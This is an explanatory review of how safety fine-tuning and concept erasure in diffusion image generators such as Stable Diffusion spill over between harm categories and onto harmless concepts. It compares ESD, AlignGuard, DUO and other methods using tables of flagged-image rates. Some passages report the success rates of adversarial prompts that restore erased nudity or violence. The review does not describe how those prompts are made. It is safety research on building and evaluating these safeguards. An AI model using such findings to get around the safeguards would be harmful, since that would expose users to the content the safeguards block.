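# Spillover of Learned Suppression Between Harm Categories and Neighboring Concepts in Diffusion Models

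## How image generators are trained to avoid content, and how spillover is measured

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that turns a written prompt into a picture by removing noise from a random starting image in many small steps. Safety researchers have most often studied Stable Diffusion, whose weights anyone can download. According to *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022), its makers trained it on more than two billion images with English captions from the web, including images that the dataset's own labels marked as possibly inappropriate. The model can produce pornography and gore, sometimes for prompts that mention neither.

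One way to stop an image generator from producing a particular kind of content is to train the finished model a little further. Spillover is a change in how often the model produces content that this training did not target. For example, a model trained not to draw nudity might also draw gore less often, or fail more often to draw a swimmer properly.

Companies do train their models this way. Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) describes several rounds of "targeted fine-tuning" to suppress certain concepts in the company's FLUX.2 models, in addition to filtering the training data and finished images. The company reports that this training removed 77 to 98 percent of the vulnerabilities in earlier versions. Its tests covered nonconsensual intimate images of real people and child sexual abuse material, but not the training's effect on violent images or ordinary pictures of people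 on a beach. Most public research on such effects uses two much older models from 2022, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5.

### How a diffusion model turns text into an image

Training starts from a real image and its caption. The training program adds a random amount of noise to the image, and the network has to predict that noise from the noisy image and the caption. The quantity to minimize is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\rVert^2\right]$$

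where $\epsilon$ is the noise that the program added, $z_t$ is the noisy image at noise level $t$, $c$ is the caption, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the prediction of a network with weights $\theta$. Generation runs the other way. It begins with pure noise, subtracts a little of the predicted noise, and repeats, typically about 50 times, until an image remains. Stable Diffusion does all this on a compressed version of the image, a design that comes from Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. One network shrinks the picture to a small grid of numbers, called a latent, and another turns the finished latent back into pixels.

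The prompt enters through a text encoder, which converts it into a list of vectors, one for each word or piece of a word. As *Attend-and-Excite* (2023) explains, Stable Diffusion borrows its encoder from CLIP, an earlier model that learned to match images with captions. Cross-attention layers then carry the word vectors into the denoising network. At each location in the image, such a layer computes a query $Q$ from the image features, compares it with a key $K$ for every word, and takes a weighted average of the words' values $V$:

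$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The softmax turns the comparison scores into weights that add up to one, and $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. In the part of the image where a hat is forming, most of the weight would fall on the word "hat". *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) calls these cross-attention layers a "gateway to the prompt". The network's other layers can contribute to a concept even when the prompt never mentions it, so a suppression method has to deal with both kinds of layer.

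The last ingredient is classifier-free guidance, which makes the image follow the prompt more closely. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, blank out the caption for a random share of the training examples, so that a single network learns to predict noise both with and without text. At each step of generation the program asks for both predictions and combines them:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t) + s\,\bigl[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t)\bigr]$$

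The bracketed term is the difference that the prompt makes, and the guidance scale $s$ sets how much of it to apply. (Ho and Salimans write the scale as $1+w$.) *Generative Models* (2026) explains that the prompt has no effect at $s=0$, that $s=1$ gives the plain prediction with text, and that values above 1 overshoot that prediction, moving further away from what the model would have drawn without a prompt. Users normally want the overshoot, and Gandikota and colleagues generate their test images at 7.5. However, it reduces the variety among the images.

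Two of the methods below suppress a concept by subtracting the bracketed term. If adding the term moves an image toward the concept, subtracting it should move the image away.

### Ways of suppressing content

A developer could instead remove the unwanted images from the training data and retrain the model from scratch. Gandikota and colleagues say this took 150,000 GPU-hours for Stable Diffusion 2.0, and the new model still produced some nudity. Filtering the output takes little computing, but anyone who has the code can delete the filter. Most researchers therefore modify the finished model.

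Concept erasure edits a model's weights to stop it from producing a named concept. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), a method by Gandikota and colleagues, needs the concept's name but no new images. To erase nudity, ESD uses a frozen copy of the original model to predict the noise twice, once with the prompt "nudity" and once with no prompt. The difference between the two predictions is the bracketed term in the guidance formula. The training program multiplies this difference by a chosen strength, subtracts it from the no-prompt prediction, and trains the edited model to output the result when the prompt is "nudity". After 1,000 of these updates, the prompt "nudity" steers the image away from nudity.

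Preference tuning works from pairs of images, one marked better than the other. It came from language models. There, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains, the usual recipe was to train a separate reward model on human comparisons and then optimize against its scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the reward model and learns from the pairs directly. Moving it to images took some work, because DPO needs to know how probable the model makes each image, and a diffusion model makes an image through a long chain of steps. Diffusion-DPO, which Wallace and colleagues published in 2024, gets around this. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) traces the derivation: a mathematical bound replaces the whole chain with single steps, and ordinary denoising errors then stand in for the probabilities. Liu, Chen and colleagues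 (2024), in *AlignGuard*, write the loss compactly. Let $\ell_\theta(x)$ be the model's error in predicting the noise on image $x$, and $\ell_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)$ the error of a frozen copy. For a preferred image $x^+$ and a rejected image $x^-$, both paired with the same prompt,

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\Bigl(-\beta\bigl\{[\ell_\theta(x^+)-\ell_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^+)]-[\ell_\theta(x^-)-\ell_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^-)]\bigr\}\Bigr)$$

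The left bracket measures how much worse the model has become at denoising the preferred image since training began, and the right bracket measures the same for the rejected image. The sigmoid $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss responds to the difference between the brackets. At the start, the model and its copy are identical, so both brackets are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. The loss falls as the model gets better at denoising the preferred image or worse at denoising the rejected one. *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Lei, Bai and colleagues, 2025) gives the longer version, which also weights each noise level.

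Two properties of this loss matter for spillover. First, the loss depends only on the difference between the two bracketed terms, so it can fall while the model gets worse at both images, as long as it gets worse faster at the rejected one. Second, the formula doesn't specify which concept to suppress. Liu and colleagues make their pairs by having a language model write a prompt around a harmful concept and then rewrite it without the harm. The image generator produces an image from each prompt, and the harmless image is treated as preferred even for the harmful prompt. Training could therefore suppress any feature that regularly distinguishes the two sets of images, such as blood, bare skin, or dim light.

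Liu and colleagues train with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a technique from Hu, Shen and colleagues' *LoRA* (2021). LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices, to add to each large weight matrix $W$.

Reinforcement learning replaces the fixed pairs with images that the model generates during training. In *SafeDiffusion-R1* (Kumar, Deria and colleagues, 2026), the model generates several images for each prompt, and a reward function scores them. The training program subtracts the group's average score from each image's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes images that scored above the average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. The reward measures how well an image matches its prompt, which on its own would favor explicit images for explicit prompts. Kumar and colleagues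 therefore shift the vector of an unsafe prompt along a safety direction before they compute the match. They find this direction by subtracting the average vector of a set of unsafe descriptions from that of a set of safe ones. An image then scores well if it fits a safer version of the prompt. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026) uses reinforcement learning to monitor the generation process while it turns unsafe prompts into safe images.

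Guidance at generation time involves no training. The Safe Latent Diffusion method of Schramowski and colleagues adds a third noise prediction to the usual two, for a text $c_S$ that describes the unwanted content:

$$\bar\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t)+s\,\bigl[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_p)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t)-\gamma\bigr],\qquad \gamma=\mu\,\bigl[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_S)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t)\bigr]$$

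Here $c_p$ is the user's prompt, and $\gamma$ points toward the unwanted content, so subtracting it steers the image away from that content. The weight $\mu$ takes a separate value for every number in the latent. It is zero wherever the prediction for the prompt exceeds the prediction for the unwanted content by at least a set threshold, which is meant to leave harmless parts of the picture alone. The standard description of unwanted content lists 20 terms, from "hate" to "cruelty", and a user can replace it with a single term. Because the guidance doesn't change the model's weights, anyone who runs the model can also switch it off. Spillover in the strict sense requires training, but researchers can also test how guidance against one named harm affects the others.

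### Where spillover can land

If a developer trains a model to avoid only sexual content and it then produces fewer violent or hateful images, the suppression has spilled over to other harm categories. A narrower test looks for spillover within one category. The developer trains the model to avoid some violent concepts, leaves others out of the training, and checks whether the model still produces those. Suppression can also spill over to harmless concepts that resemble the target in meaning or appearance, such as a swimmer or a marble statue in a museum, which the developer did not intend to remove.

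Spillover from one kind of harmful content to another may be useful, because no list of harms is complete. Liu and colleagues train on 723 harmful concepts, but users will think of more, and a developer benefits if suppression reaches those too. The benefit depends on who is using the model, though. Lei and colleagues point out that a parent and a researcher who studies trauma need different limits. Someone illustrating a history of the First World War would be worse off if training against nudity had also stopped the model from depicting the wounded.

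Damage to harmless neighboring concepts has no such safety benefit. The model may draw a swimmer deformed, add a coat, or leave the swimmer out. The good and bad kinds of spillover may also share a cause, since a blunt edit that incidentally reduces gore could distort swimmers too. Researchers who measure only harmful content therefore cannot tell a broad safety gain from general damage to the model.

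### Measuring it

Most studies of harm categories use Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P), a collection that Schramowski and colleagues built from prompts people had typed into Stable Diffusion. They chose seven categories (hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity) and described them with 26 keywords. For each keyword, they took the prompts behind the top 250 results on Lexica, a search site for generated images. Removing duplicates left 4,703 prompts, some of them in more than one category. Lexica matches the keyword to the image, so a prompt need not contain the keyword or anything like it. An automatic toxicity checker flagged the wording of only 1.5 percent of the prompts. I2P is therefore a good test of whether a model has stopped producing a kind of content or has only stopped responding to its name.

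Researchers usually check the generated images with two programs. Q16 flags inappropriate content of any kind, and NudeNet detects exposed body parts. Schramowski and colleagues generated ten images for each prompt and counted an image as inappropriate if either program flagged it, with NudeNet set to count only exposed genitals. The flagged rate is the share of images that the programs flag, which they call "inappropriate probability" and others call a harmful rate or an attack success rate. Stable Diffusion 1.4 had a flagged rate of 39 percent overall, ranging from 34 percent on the harassment and illegal-activity prompts to 52 percent on the shocking ones.

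The category in these figures comes from the prompt. The flagged rate for violence, for example, is the share of images from violence prompts that a detector flagged for any reason, including nudity. Q16 also flags some harmless images.

Because the categories start from different levels, a fall of ten percentage points means more in one than in another. The relative drop corrects for this. It divides the fall in the flagged rate by the rate before training:

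$$\text{relative drop}=\frac{\text{rate before}-\text{rate after}}{\text{rate before}}$$

The transfer ratio then compares a category that the training left out with the one that it targeted:

$$\text{transfer ratio}=\frac{\text{relative drop, untrained category}}{\text{relative drop, trained category}}$$

Suppose a developer trains a model to avoid only sexual content. The model's flagged rate on sexual prompts falls from 50 to 10 percent, a relative drop of 40/50, or 80 percent. On violence prompts, the rate falls from 40 to 30 percent, a relative drop of 10/40, or 25 percent. The transfer ratio is 0.25/0.80, or about 0.31, so the relative drop for violence was a little under a third of the drop for sexual content. A ratio of 0 would mean no spillover, a ratio of 1 would mean equal relative suppression of both categories, and a negative ratio would mean that violent images had become more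 common. The ratio means little when the rate for the trained category has barely changed, because the denominator is then close to zero.

A high ratio can result from training that damaged the model. If a model drew only gray rectangles after training, and the detectors flagged none of them, both categories would drop by 100 percent and the ratio would be 1.

Harmless neighbors need a different test, because a picture of a swimmer should go unflagged both before and after training. The test has to check whether the picture still shows a swimmer. For everyday objects, Gandikota and colleagues prompt the model with "an image of a" followed by the object's name, and count how often an image classifier's top prediction is that object. Many papers report only two broader scores, computed on captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares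 the overall statistics of generated and real images, and a CLIP score measures how well each image fits its caption. Both average over thousands of ordinary scenes, so they could barely change even if the model stopped producing recognizable swimmers.

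## Erasing the word nudity and testing seven harm categories

Gandikota and colleagues ran the first direct test of spillover between harm categories in 2023 and reported it in the appendix to their ESD paper. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 to avoid only the word "nudity", then measured the flagged rate in all seven I2P categories. The rate fell in every category, but unevenly. In the mildest version of the edit, it dropped by 54 percent for sexual prompts and 14 percent for violence prompts.

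### The training target

ESD aims for a model that rarely produces images fitting an unwanted description $c$. Let $P^*(x)$ be the probability that the original model produces image $x$, and $P^*(c\mid x)$ the probability that $c$ describes that image. The new model should satisfy

$$P_\theta(x)\propto\frac{P^*(x)}{P^*(c\mid x)^{\eta}}$$

The better an image fits the description, the more the division lowers its probability relative to other images. The exponent $\eta$ sets the strength of the edit, and at $\eta=0$ nothing changes.

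Bayes' rule replaces $P^*(c\mid x)$ with $P^*(x\mid c)P(c)/P^*(x)$. The next step is to take logarithms and then the gradient with respect to $x$. $P(c)$ drops out because it doesn't depend on the image:

$$\nabla\log P_\theta(x)=\nabla\log P^*(x)-\eta\,\bigl[\nabla\log P^*(x\mid c)-\nabla\log P^*(x)\bigr]$$

Each gradient is the direction in which to change an image to make it more probable. For a noisy image, this direction is the opposite of the noise that a diffusion model predicts, up to a scale factor. Noise predictions can therefore take the place of the gradients, which gives the training target:

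$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)\leftarrow\epsilon^*(z_t)-\eta\,\bigl[\epsilon^*(z_t,c)-\epsilon^*(z_t)\bigr]$$

Here $\epsilon^*$ is the frozen original model's prediction. The right-hand side is the classifier-free guidance formula with the scale set to $-\eta$, so the edited model learns to do permanently what negative guidance does during generation. The edited model produces the partly denoised images $z_t$ from the prompt $c$.

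The target applies to only one prompt. It has no term for violence and none that keeps the predictions for other prompts unchanged. If a violence prompt produces a different picture afterward, that is a side effect of changing weights that all prompts share.

### Which weights to edit

Gandikota and colleagues built two versions of ESD. ESD-x edits only the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters the model. ESD-u edits the other layers, so it can't easily confine a change to prompts that contain the word "nudity".

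In their example, ESD-x removed Van Gogh's style mainly when the prompt named him, while ESD-u also removed parts of his style from images in other artists' styles. The evidence for ESD-u is a grid of sample images. The evidence for ESD-x also includes a small user study, in which 13 people rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that an image was an artist's real work. Imitations of untargeted artists averaged 2.92 after ESD-x, compared with 3.21 for the original model, so ESD-x damaged other styles only slightly.

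Erasing a phrase with ESD-x also affects prompts that word the same concept differently. The researchers erased five paraphrases of the Eiffel Tower, such as "Famous Tower in Paris", and then generated 100 images from prompts that named the tower. The tower appeared in 79 of the original model's images and in an average of 38 from the edited models.

For nudity they preferred ESD-u, since many I2P prompts that produce nude images never mention nudity.

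### The seven categories

The table gives the flagged rate in percent, with the relative drop in brackets. The last column is for a model trained on the 20 harms in Safe Latent Diffusion's standard description, which include violence, blood and weapons.

| Prompt category | Original | "nudity", ESD-u, η = 1 | "nudity", ESD-u, η = 10 | "nudity", ESD-x, η = 3 | 20 harms, ESD-u, η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
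| Sexual | 35 | 16 (54%) | 8 (77%) | 23 (34%) | 17 (51%) |
| Harassment | 34 | 16 (53%) | 15 (56%) | 29 (15%) | 16 (53%) |
| Hate | 40 | 25 (38%) | 13 (68%) | 30 (25%) | 17 (58%) |
| Shocking | 52 | 41 (21%) | 27 (48%) | 46 (12%) | 16 (69%) |
| Self-harm | 40 | 32 (20%) | 18 (55%) | 35 (13%) | 22 (45%) |
| Illegal activity | 34 | 29 (15%) | 16 (53%) | 32 (6%) | 22 (35%) |
| Violence | 43 | 37 (14%) | 26 (40%) | 41 (5%) | 24 (44%) |

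At $\eta=1$, the transfer ratio from sexual content to harassment is 0.98, which would mean almost complete spillover. For violence it is 0.26. Part of the harassment figure may come from the detectors, which count nudity as a hit whatever the prompt's category. Small differences in the table are also weak evidence, because the harassment rate at $\eta=3$ was 18 percent, higher than at 1 or 10, although a stronger edit should have lowered it.

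At $\eta=3$, ESD-x spilled over less than ESD-u in all six untargeted categories. For violence, its transfer ratio was 0.14, compared with 0.32 for ESD-u. This fits the design, since ESD-x changes only the layers that take the prompt as input.

Targeting violence by name worked better than relying on spillover. The 20-harm model cut the violence rate by 44 percent, about three times as much as the "nudity" model at the same strength. But the longer list made almost no difference for sexual and harassment prompts.

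### Spillover or general damage

Raising $\eta$ from 1 to 10 nearly tripled the relative drop for violence, from 14 to 40 percent, but it also damaged the model, which may account for some of the extra drop. Gandikota and colleagues ran their object-recognition test on the nudity-erased models, with 1,000 images of each of ten objects. At $\eta=1$, the edit removed 83 percent of nudity cases and lowered the classifier's accuracy by 7 percent. At $\eta=3$ the figures were 88 and 14 percent, and at $\eta=10$ they were 92 and 34 percent.

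General damage is a poor explanation for the results at $\eta=1$, though. Object recognition fell by only 7 percent there, while the flagged rate fell by 53 percent for harassment and 14 percent for violence. General damage should have lowered those two rates more evenly. The usual quality scores don't help separate the two explanations. On COCO captions, the CLIP score was 0.1585 at $\eta=1$ and 0.1586 at $\eta=3$, although the loss in object recognition doubled.

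A better check is whether the image is still relevant to the prompt. Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, use a vision-language model to sort images into four groups: safe, partly violating, fully violating, and not relevant to the prompt. Among other methods, they tested RECE, from Gong, Chen and colleagues' *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), which computes its edit with a formula instead of gradual training. On 79 prompts that attackers had designed to bring nudity back, RECE left no full violations, so a detector that only looks for nudity would have given it a perfect score, but 46 percent of its images were irrelevant to the prompt. Only 8 percent of ESD's images were irrelevant, compared with 4 percent for the original model. Nobody had run this check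 on the violence prompts in the 2023 table, so the 40 percent drop at $\eta=10$ remains ambiguous.

ESD's seven-category test did not become standard. Gong and colleagues ran all 4,703 I2P prompts but counted only exposed body parts, as did *TEA* (2026), which presents a method that edits the text encoder. Such a count cannot measure effects on violence, but it showed that suppression can miss part of its own target. In Gong and colleagues' test, ESD cut detections of female nudity from 204 to 15 but of male nudity only from 56 to 13. They attribute the gap to the word "nudity" itself. When they prompted the original model with it 60 times, the detector found 89 female body parts and one male. *TEA*'s method removed more than 99 percent of all detections and did about as well on male bodies as on female ones, so the gap isn't inevitable.

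### What happens when violence is the target

The 14 percent drop in violence is much smaller than the 54 percent drop in sexual content, but closer to the drop ESD achieves when it targets violence directly. In *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Yin, Tian and colleagues (2025) erased nudity, violence and illegal activity separately from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tested each edited model on I2P prompts from the matching category. ESD cut the nudity rate from 92 to 14 percent, a drop of 85 percent, but cut the violence rate only from 43 to 27 percent, a drop of 37 percent. The rate for illegal activity fell from 38 to 29 percent.

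Gandikota and colleagues' strongest "nudity" model had a violence rate of 26 percent, about the same as this model trained against violence itself. The comparison is rough, because Yin and colleagues used 101 violence prompts and only the Q16 detector. Still, it suggests that spillover to violence is weak partly because ESD suppresses violence poorly in general.

Yin and colleagues' own method, S-GRACE, did much better on ordinary prompts, with rates of 7 percent for violence and 12 percent for illegal activity. In each round, the program searches for text vectors that still make the edited model produce the target, then trains the text encoder against them. For nudity, the images from these vectors matched a description of nudity well. For violence and illegal activity, the search drifted away from the target in every round, so the training partly targeted the wrong content. With prompts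 from an attack called UnlearnDiff, the S-GRACE model still produced the target 38 percent of the time for violence and 73 percent for illegal activity, compared with 13 percent for nudity. Yin and colleagues call complete erasure of violence and illegal activity an open challenge.

Violence does not resist every method, however. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, compared 13 methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They erased nudity, violence and horror one at a time, and used a model that answers questions about pictures to count how many images still showed the theme. These are their relative drops on I2P, in percent:

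| Method | Nudity | Violence | Horror |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | 72 | 15 | 7 |
| ESD-x | 48 | 35 | 17 |
| AdvUnlearn | 82 | 78 | 44 |
| Ablating Concepts | 47 | 79 | 27 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion (medium) | 68 | 84 | 61 |

Ablating Concepts, which uses safe images to train the model toward a replacement for the target, removed violence far better than nudity. So did Safe Latent Diffusion, which involves no training. ESD-u's failure on violence is therefore largely specific to that method. Chen and colleagues suspect the cause is its settings, which they kept the same for every theme. In an earlier version of the study, *Comprehensive Assessment and Analysis for NSFW Content Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion models* (2025), Chen, Li and colleagues observe that ESD-u suits tangible targets and ESD-x suits violent or disturbing atmosphere. Successfully erasing violence can also make images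 match everyday captions less well. AdvUnlearn trains the text encoder against adversarial prompts, and its CLIP score on everyday captions was 23.9 after it erased nudity but 20.9 after it erased violence.

The earlier version also casts doubt on the 20-harm result from 2023. Chen and colleagues trained ESD-u on the same 20 terms and found only 5 percent fewer unsafe images across four prompt collections, whereas Gandikota and colleagues had found drops of 35 to 69 percent. The two teams used different detectors and partly different prompts, which may explain some of the gap, but the older figures don't reliably predict how well erasing a long list of harms will work.

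The trouble with violence may arise partly because the word covers things that look quite different. Chen and colleagues tested this with negative prompts, which steer the image away from a chosen word during generation. Steering away from "violence" removed 74 percent of the unsafe images from prompts about fights and 70 percent from prompts about weapons, but only 39 percent from prompts about blood. Steering away from "blood" removed none for fights and 10 percent for weapons. Steering away from "nudity" worked more evenly, removing 60 to 100 percent of the unsafe images for related words. The samples were small, apparently 20 images or fewer for each pair of words.

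None of these comparisons measures spillover between categories, because the researchers tested each model only on the theme they had targeted. The same is true of the single-category results in Kil and colleagues' 2026 study, which covers all seven I2P categories with 60 prompts in each. Their method steers parts of the image toward safe alternatives during generation, without changing the model's weights. Measured by the share of images that were safe or only partly violating, violence was one of the easier categories at 88 percent, compared with 98 percent for sexual prompts, 58 percent for self-harm and 47 percent for illegal activity.

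When Kil and colleagues targeted all seven categories at once, the share for illegal activity rose from 47 to 65 percent and the share for self-harm from 58 to 67 percent, while the share for sexual prompts fell from 98 to 88 percent. The researchers suggest that targeting neighboring categories catches content that targeting a single one misses, such as self-harm within a violent scene. With 60 prompts per category, the gain for illegal activity is 11 images.

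Newer models have had less testing. Yin and colleagues found that on SDXL, a larger Stable Diffusion model, ESD reduced nudity only from 11.3 to 10.3 percent of I2P images, while S-GRACE reduced it to 5.4 percent. On Stable Diffusion 3, Kil and colleagues' method raised the average share of safe or partly violating images across the seven categories from 41 to 65 percent.

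## Preference training on one harm category at a time

Preference tuning can spill over almost completely. Liu and colleagues trained seven small corrections for Stable Diffusion 1.5, each on one harm category, and tested each on all seven. The flagged rate averaged 51 percent before training. It fell to 16 percent in the targeted category and to 19 percent in the other six, a transfer ratio of 0.93. Liu and colleagues released the method as SafetyDPO in December 2024 and renamed it AlignGuard in a June 2025 revision.

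### Building the training pairs

Liu and colleagues' dataset, CoProV2, contains 23,690 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, 15,690 for training and 8,000 for testing. Its 723 concepts are keywords such as "homicide", in the same seven categories as I2P. A language model, Mistral-Nemo-Instruct, writes each harmful prompt and then rewrites it without the harm.

Liu and colleagues say that the rewriting should change a caption's meaning as little as possible, but the instructions in their supplement ask the language model for "a very positive statement" and allow it to be the opposite of the original. The instructions also ask the model to remove hateful, violent, sexual and offensive content, whatever the caption's category. A caption about a street fight could become one about friends dancing at a street party. The two pictures would then differ in light, color and facial expression as well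 as in blood and fists.

### The two loss terms

Call the unsafe and safe prompts $p^U$ and $p^S$, and their images $x^U$ and $x^S$. AlignGuard applies the Diffusion-DPO loss twice to each pair:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(x^S,x^U,p^U)+\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(x^S,x^U,p^S)$$

The first image in each bracket is the preferred one. The first term trains the model to draw the safe scene when the prompt asks for the unsafe one. On its own, this term rewards the model for ignoring its prompt, which could make it follow ordinary prompts less well. The second term uses the same two images with the safe prompt, which the safe image matches.

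The second term probably also encourages spillover. The loss penalizes the unsafe image under both prompts, so the model learns to avoid that image's features however the prompt is worded. When Liu and colleagues left out the second term, the final model's flagged rate rose from 7 to 16 percent, and its images matched everyday captions less well.

The choice of preferred image also affects how well the training works. Language models usually learn to refuse a harmful request, and Liu and colleagues tried the two nearest visual equivalents, a black image and a warning sign on top of the unsafe picture. The final flagged rate was 21 percent with black images and 16 percent with warning signs. Black images also raised the FID on everyday captions from 70 to 85, a sign of damage. A similar safe scene worked best, with a flagged rate of 7 percent. The reasoning is that if two pictures share a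 layout and a subject, the loss depends mainly on what makes one of them harmful. A black image differs from the unsafe picture in every respect, so the pair doesn't indicate which features to remove.

### Seven experts on seven categories

Liu and colleagues trained a separate LoRA, which they called a safety expert, on each category for 2,000 steps. The table gives the flagged rates in percent on the CoProV2 test prompts, with each expert's own category in bold. The last column is the average of each row.

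| Trained on | Hate | Harassment | Violence | Self-harm | Sexual | Shocking | Illegal activity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 49 | 48 | 54 | 59 | 54 | 52 | 44 | 51 |
| Hate | **11** | 15 | 19 | 16 | 11 | 17 | 11 | 14 |
| Harassment | 17 | **16** | 20 | 23 | 19 | 16 | 15 | 18 |
| Violence | 18 | 15 | **16** | 19 | 18 | 17 | 16 | 17 |
| Self-harm | 21 | 24 | 26 | **25** | 22 | 24 | 23 | 24 |
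| Sexual | 18 | 19 | 25 | 25 | **16** | 21 | 19 | 20 |
| Shocking | 17 | 18 | 22 | 20 | 15 | **19** | 16 | 18 |
| Illegal activity | 17 | 14 | 19 | 20 | 20 | 21 | **12** | 18 |
| All seven, one LoRA | 17 | 21 | 22 | 22 | 16 | 21 | 18 | 20 |
| Seven experts, merged | 6 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 4 | 7 |

The sexual expert cut the violence rate from 54 to 25 percent, for a transfer ratio of 0.76. That is about three times the 0.26 of the mildest ESD-u edit against "nudity". The violence expert had stronger spillover, with a ratio of 0.95. It cut the sexual rate from 54 to 18 percent, close to the 16 percent the sexual expert reached.

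In five of the seven categories, the lowest rate came from an expert trained on a different category. For example, the hate expert had a lower rate on sexual prompts, 11 percent, than the sexual expert did. The self-harm expert did poorly in every category and tied for last on self-harm. The choice of training set mattered more than whether it matched the test category, since the experts' averages range from 14 to 24 percent and matching lowers the rate by only about two points.

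The ranking of the experts may partly reflect chance, because the table shows one result per expert and no repeated training runs. Another experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests that results can vary considerably. When they trained on 10, 25, 50 and 100 percent of the data, the final flagged rates were 10, 16, 17 and 7 percent, although one would expect the rate to fall steadily with more data. Still, chance cannot explain why all 42 combinations of an expert and an untargeted category show a large drop.

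### Why training on one category suppresses the others

Liu and colleagues attribute the spillover to visual features that the categories share. For example, blood appears in scenes of both violence and self-harm. They also suggest that hate prompts may include sexual slurs, which would explain the hate expert's result on sexual prompts.

Violence and self-harm don't transfer to each other unusually well, although they should if blood in both kinds of image were the main cause of transfer. The violence expert scored 19 percent on self-harm, close to the average of 20 or 21 percent for all experts trained on other categories. The self-harm expert scored 26 percent on violence, the worst result of any expert on that category. Shared features could still play a role, since blood could be common in all seven categories, but the similarity between two particular categories predicts little about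 transfer between them.

The categories also overlap in the training data. For every concept, the instructions for writing unsafe captions require offensive, violent or sexual content and include the same two worked examples, one about a gun and one about a sexual term. In the supplement's sample prompts, one hate prompt describes a massacre and one harassment prompt describes sexual touching. Some of the apparent spillover could therefore come from direct training on the category that was supposed to be left out. Liu and colleagues don't report how many captions contain a second kind of harm.

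#### A general pull toward the safe images

Another possible cause is that the preferred images share a similar look. All seven experts learned to favor images from "very positive" captions, so each could have learned to make scenes brighter and more cheerful, which would reduce every kind of harm.

Some evidence from the merged model supports this. In a study, 23 volunteers judged that AlignGuard's pictures matched harmless prompts slightly better than the original model's. Liu and colleagues suggest that the pictures improved because the model was trained on safe images, which often have "visually pleasing effects". If so, the preferred style had spread to harmless prompts. *SPOT* (Lee, Yoon and Kang, 2026) also reports a change in ordinary pictures. In its test on COCO captions, AlignGuard raised the FID from 32.3 to 38.8, whereas Liu and colleagues had measured an increase of about one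 point.

But a cheerful style can't be the whole explanation, and pushing the model away from harmful pictures must also lower the flagged rate. Training with black images cut that rate from 51 to 21 percent, although those pairs contained no pleasant scene to imitate. Training with warning signs cut it to 16 percent and barely changed the scores for everyday captions. AlignGuard also didn't make the pictures more alike. A measure of how different two images look averaged 0.71 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 both before and after training.

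Image quality is harder to judge for the separate experts, because Liu and colleagues give FID and CLIP scores only for the final model. Even a model with good scores could have lost detail. Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) tested DES, a method that retrains the text encoder, in *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. DES slightly improved the FID, but the images did 6.2 percent worse on a test of whether they matched the objects, colors and numbers in the prompt. Yousaf and colleagues list AlignGuard among the methods whose developers reported only FID and CLIP scores.

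#### Closer pairs

If loosely matched pairs cause spillover, closer pairs should reduce it. In *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models*, Park, Yun and colleagues (2024) had already warned that replacing words in a prompt often changes unrelated parts of the picture. Their method, DUO, creates the safe picture by editing the unsafe one. It uses SDEdit to add noise to the unsafe picture, then remove the noise while steering away from the unwanted concept. The safe version keeps the rough composition of the original. For violence, they trained separate LoRAs on blood, suffering, guns and horror and then combined them, because a single LoRA couldn't handle such a varied category.

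Liu and colleagues later trained one DUO model on violence and another on nudity, both from Stable Diffusion 1.5, and tested each on both categories. These are the flagged rates in percent:

| Model | Violence, CoProV2 | Sexual, CoProV2 | Violence, I2P | Sexual, I2P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54 | 54 | 25 | 41 |
| DUO, violence | 25 | 29 | 16 | 26 |
| DUO, nudity | 36 | 42 | 16 | 39 |

Even with closer pairs, the violence model's suppression spilled over strongly beyond violence, with a transfer ratio of 0.86 on CoProV2 and about 1 on I2P. The training also did some general damage, raising the FID on everyday captions from 70 to 77.

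The nudity model's results are stranger, because it reduced violence more than sexual content. Violence fell by 33 percent on CoProV2 and 36 percent on I2P, while sexual content fell by only 22 and 5 percent. General damage is an unlikely cause, since the model's scores on everyday captions barely changed. Features that violence shares with nudity don't easily explain why violence fell more than the model's own target. In Park and colleagues' tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, DUO stopped nudity for nearly 90 percent of the prompts that attackers had designed to produce it. Their detector counted only exposed body parts, so the weak result in Liu and colleagues' test could come from Q16 flagging sexual images for other reasons, or from training settings that were too weak.

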